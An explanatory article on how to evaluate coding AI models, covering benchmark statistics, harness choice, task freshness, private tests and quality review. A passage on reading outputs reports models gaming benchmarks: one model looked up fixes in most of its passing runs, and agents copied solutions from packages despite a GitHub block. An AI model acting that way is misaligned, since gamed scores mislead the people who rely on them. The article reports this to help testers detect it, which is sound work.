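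Some leaderboards let readers filter the results. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks from 12 projects, sorted by language and type of work. GPT-5.6 Sol led on tasks that combined a Python server with a TypeScript web page, while Claude models did best on Elixir and Go. But if a filter leaves only 15 tasks, two lucky runs can change a score by 13 points.

### Where a contest-style test fits

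A contest-style test suits work that is mainly designing algorithms, such as scheduling or route planning, where the code is largely self-contained and speed matters. For problems with no exact answer, an optimisation benchmark like ALE-Bench is a closer match to the work.

A contest benchmark also makes a good regression check, a test rerun after every change to a model to catch lost ability. Shibaev and colleagues would keep single-score benchmarks for this kind of quick iteration, but not as final evidence. Contest problems also take fewer tokens to run than repository tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 3,800 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem, compared with roughly 29,000 output tokens per task on Senior SWE-Bench. When NVIDIA compressed its contest model, a contest test was enough to reveal a loss of 6.6 points.

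Contest problems are also useful for measuring reasoning without a harness. If a researcher gives two checkpoints the same problems, with one attempt per problem and no tools, any difference in their scores can't come from how well they use tools. Because the test leaves out tool use, it also can't show whether training has made a model a better agent.

A contest-style test is the wrong choice when the work is inside existing code or other people have to maintain the result, because a model with excellent contest scores can still write code that runs but ignores much of the project. It is also a poor way to choose between leading models, whose scores on the older contest benchmarks are almost equal.

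### Fix the harness and the budget

A company that plans to buy a coding agent should test each model in the harness that comes with it, because that is the product its developers will use. A company that will build the model into its own software should use its own harness. A neutral harness suits researchers who want to compare only the models. Snorkel AI used mini-SWE-agent for this reason, although Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 did somewhat better in their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

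Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined 254 public submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on SWE-bench Verified in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The order of the harnesses also depended on the model. Between Agentless and epam-ai-run, one did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. Different teams built these systems at different times, so the harness isn't the only cause of these differences, but a buyer can't assume that a ranking from one harness will hold in another.

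The limits on time and money should match what the company would spend on real work. Testers should decide beforehand whether a run that hits a limit counts as a failure, and Liu and colleagues recommend publishing the number of such runs alongside the score. If many runs stop at a limit, or the ranking changes when the limit is raised, the limit was too low.

Price can matter as much as the score. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 led Senior SWE-Bench with 29.1%, at about $29 of output tokens per task, and Grok 4.5 scored 17.2% at about $1. That is about $100 per solved task for Fable 5 and $6 for Grok 4.5. But somebody has to check every attempt, including the bad ones. If a check costs r dollars, a solved task costs:

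- (29 + r) / 0.291 dollars with Fable 5
- (1 + r) / 0.172 dollars with Grok 4.5

The two are equal when r is about $40. If checking an attempt takes an engineer an hour, Fable 5 is probably cheaper. This ignores the cost of input tokens and of bad changes that reviewers miss, so it is only a rough guide.

### Check how fresh the tasks are

The best tasks for comparing models are newer than every candidate's training data. Older tasks are good enough for regression checks, where a tester compares two versions of a model trained on the same data. Newer tasks may have more faults, though, because fewer people have checked them.

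Snorkel AI built 100 tasks from pull requests dated February 2026 or later. It published 50 and kept 50 private, choosing the halves so that current models scored about the same on both. If a later model does much better on the public half, that suggests the answers leaked. With only 50 tasks in each half, though, the gap would have to be around 20 points to stand out clearly.

### Run enough tasks

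Any benchmark is a sample of the work a model might do, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a score p on n tasks, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. If a second model is tested independently, on other tasks, its score varies too, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.5 points. By the usual convention, chance is an unlikely explanation once the difference reaches 1.96 times its standard error, which is about 5 points here.

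Usually both models attempt the same tasks, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Suppose A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and B solves 388, a lead of 2.4 points. Both solve 370 and both fail 82, and those 452 tasks don't help show which model is better. Of the other 48, A alone solves 30 and B alone solves 18. If the models were equally good, each of these 48 tasks would be as likely to be solved by A as by B. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would then occur about 11% of the time, so the p-value is roughly 0.1, which is weak evidence that A is better.

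Statisticians call this McNemar's test. Liu and colleagues give a quick approximation, where b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one of the models solved. The lead is significant if

|b − c| ≥ 1.96√(b + c)

Here the right-hand side is 1.96 × √48 ≈ 13.6, so A would need a lead of 14 tasks instead of 12. The exact test requires 16. Either way, a lead of about 3 points would be enough, compared with 5 for independent tests.

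A test that can just detect a 5-point lead will still miss a true 5-point lead about half the time. To detect a real difference in four out of five experiments, testers need a bigger gap or more tasks. Liu and colleagues estimate the following for independent tests of models that score around 65%:

| Number of tasks | Smallest gap the test will usually detect |
|---|---|
| 50 | 23 points |
| 80 | 19 points |
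| 100 | 17 points |
| 500 | 8.2 points |

Running 100 tasks five times still tests a model on only 100 tasks, and a tester who counts them as 500 may mistake chance differences between models for real ones. One check is to split the tasks randomly in half and see whether the same model leads on both halves.

### The top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

Liu and colleagues applied the paired test to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026. Its entries dated from 2023 to 2025, so it did not include the newest models, which score above 95%. The top two systems each solved 396 tasks. Both solved 378 of these, and each solved 18 that the other didn't. The top ten systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only the remaining 164.

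None of the 29 pairs of adjacent systems in the top thirty differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Systems up to five places apart didn't differ significantly either. The method can detect large differences. On the original SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, it found significant differences in 14 of 23 adjacent pairs.

Removing the tasks that every system solves or every system fails doesn't help separate closely ranked systems. It widened the range of scores in the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the paired test still separated no neighbours, because those tasks never affected its result. Adding more tasks of the same kind is impractical, since separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000. The useful tasks are those that only one of the two systems solves, provided they mostly favour the same system.

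Liu and colleagues would replace the ranking with tiers. Their method divides the top thirty systems into groups of eight, twelve and ten, or into two groups if they correct for the number of comparisons. Systems in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, because 500 tasks may be too few to reveal a real difference. The tests also understate the uncertainty, because they use only one run for most systems. A buyer can still rule out the lower tiers and then choose within the top one by price or speed.

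### Read a sample of the outputs

Reading a model's outputs catches problems that scores miss. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could evidently solve most of the tasks it had looked up without doing so, but the lookups had still inflated its score by 14 points. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

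Looked-up answers can also change a ranking. When Superconductor corrected its published comparison of coding agents for runs that used them, Grok 4.5 in Cursor dropped to a tie for third, and Composer 2.5 fell from 8th to 16th.

Blocking the website that hosts a project's code doesn't always stop an agent from finding the solution. Snorkel AI blocked GitHub but let agents install software packages, so an agent could download a package built from the project and copy the finished code from it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition deals with this by giving a zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

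A tester should read passes, which reveal looked-up answers and lenient tests, as well as failures, which reveal overly strict tests and harness problems. Thirty randomly chosen passes are a reasonable start. If none is faulty, the true share of faulty passes is probably below 10%. Liu and colleagues also advise saving every patch with the grading software's report, rejecting patches that edit the test files, and never relying on an agent's own account of whether it succeeded.

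### Building a private test from past changes

A company's own history is a good source of tasks, because the code is private and the changes are real examples of the work. A small test can be built as follows:

1. Choose 50 to 100 recent changes that are typical of the work, including some that had no bug report or tests.
2. Restore the project to its state before each change. Remove the later version history and block internet access, so that the agent can't find the answer.
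3. Write the request as a colleague would. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* page contrasts a SWE-Bench Pro task with 6,008 characters of instructions and a more realistic request of 639.
4. Write tests for the behaviour that the request asks for.
5. Try the tests on four versions of the project. The original change and a different correct solution should pass, and the unchanged project and a deliberately incomplete solution should fail.

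The fourth step is the hardest, because the tests have to accept correct solutions that look nothing like the original. Snorkel AI's main rule is to test what a user or another program can observe, such as the output of a command, and not to test internal functions. In one Senior SWE-Bench task, the agent must make Harbor run evaluations in several steps. The original developer put the steps in a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked as well, so a test that looks for `steps` is unfair unless the request mentions that name.

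Some requirements are fair to test even if the request leaves them out. Snorkel AI counts among these established practices that affect how the software works, such as using the project's existing login system. It also counts general practices with no reasonable alternative, such as returning data in batches when a request could return 20 million items.

When a solution can take many forms, fixed tests may not be enough. Snorkel AI has an AI agent write tests for each submitted solution, following an expert's instructions, and runs them like ordinary tests. It checks repeatedly that the original solution passes and an empty one fails. This allows short, realistic requests, but it costs more and gives slightly different results each time. Just asking a strong agent to write the tests didn't work, and most of Snorkel AI's research went into making the method reliable. A small team would probably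 do better to name a few essential interfaces in the request and keep its tests fixed.

The merged change can be wrong too. In FrontierCode 2.0, 80% of Cognition's reference solutions differ from the code the project merged, and Cognition found a security hole in one merged change during an audit. The tasks also become too easy as models improve, so a private test needs new tasks from time to time.

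### Grading quality by review

Passing tests is a low bar if developers have to live with the code, as METR's maintainers showed when they turned down many patches that had passed. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how Cognition and the maintainers of 36 open-source projects built a benchmark around whether a change is good enough to merge. Much of the grading is automatic:

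- The agent's own tests have to fail on the old code, since a test that passes there hasn't captured the problem.
- The change has to stay within limits on which files it touches and how many lines it alters.
- The project has to build and pass its style checks.
- A language model judges whether the code follows the project's conventions.

The essential criteria, which Cognition calls blockers, go beyond correctness. In one task, the agent has to send all of a C++ program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but another reviewer might have let it through with a comment, so a company should choose its own blockers.

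FrontierCode 2.0 also has criteria for thoroughness. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

Each task's author checks the grading by trying to get a good score with a bad solution, then writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to see whether their scores differ as they should. Each task took over 40 hours.

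Senior SWE-Bench uses a language model to compare the code with the surrounding project and the reference solution. To count as a "tasteful" solve, a solution must pass all the tests, be less than twice the allowed size and reach minimum marks for quality. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, these requirements make a large difference:

| Model | Passes the tests | Also meets the quality requirements |
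|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% |

The order reverses, although the gaps in the right-hand column are too small to rank the three. Vendors with a commercial interest in the results run both benchmarks. Cognition sells a coding agent, and Snorkel AI sells data and evaluations. Cognition doesn't plan to publish its tasks, so outsiders can't check its claim of 81% fewer wrong passes than SWE-Bench Pro.

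A company can also ask its own developers to review the patches without telling them which model wrote each one. It should mix in some human-written patches to show how strict the reviewers are. Shibaev and colleagues warn that human review is expensive, that standards differ between projects, and that reviewers may prefer style to substance. Even so, it is the closest substitute for the actual decision to accept or reject a patch.

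### What publishers of scores should report

Shibaev and colleagues recommend different evaluations depending on the claim being tested. For the most capable general models, they want open-ended trials, such as hackathons in which organisers randomly assign AI assistants to teams and judge both the results and the experience of using the assistants. For small models and new training methods, they recommend a suite of varied tasks. For a model with a narrow use, such as one trained on a single company's code, they recommend a study with the people who will use it.

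In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks for an audit trail with every leaderboard. Each score should come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should also report a score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its internal "Expert-SWE" test without describing the tasks or how it had checked them.

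The audit trail seems the more practical proposal, because a benchmark's makers already have most of the information it requires. Liu and colleagues would add the exact model and harness to it. Only 61 of the 134 submissions they studied on Verified had a single usable label for the model.

### The cost of testing widely

The main objection to wide testing is that it can take too many resources. Shibaev and colleagues cite Jordan and colleagues (2024), who make this argument about rigorous benchmarking and recommend controlled experiments on how methods work instead. Shibaev and colleagues reply that such experiments are valuable but don't show where a method is useful. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't reduce the resources that testing requires.

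For a company choosing a model, the labour of preparing test tasks probably costs more than the computing. At 40 hours per task, FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours. If an engineer needs three hours to prepare a simpler task, a set of 50 takes 150 hours, while running Fable 5 once on the set would cost about $1,450 at Senior SWE-Bench's prices. The company can reduce the number of runs by first narrowing the field with public scores, and it can reuse the tasks when new models come out.

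A set of 50 tasks can reliably detect only large differences between models. If model A alone solves ten tasks and model B alone solves two, the p-value is about 0.04. If the split is nine to three, it is about 0.15, and the company can either add more tasks or take the cheaper model.
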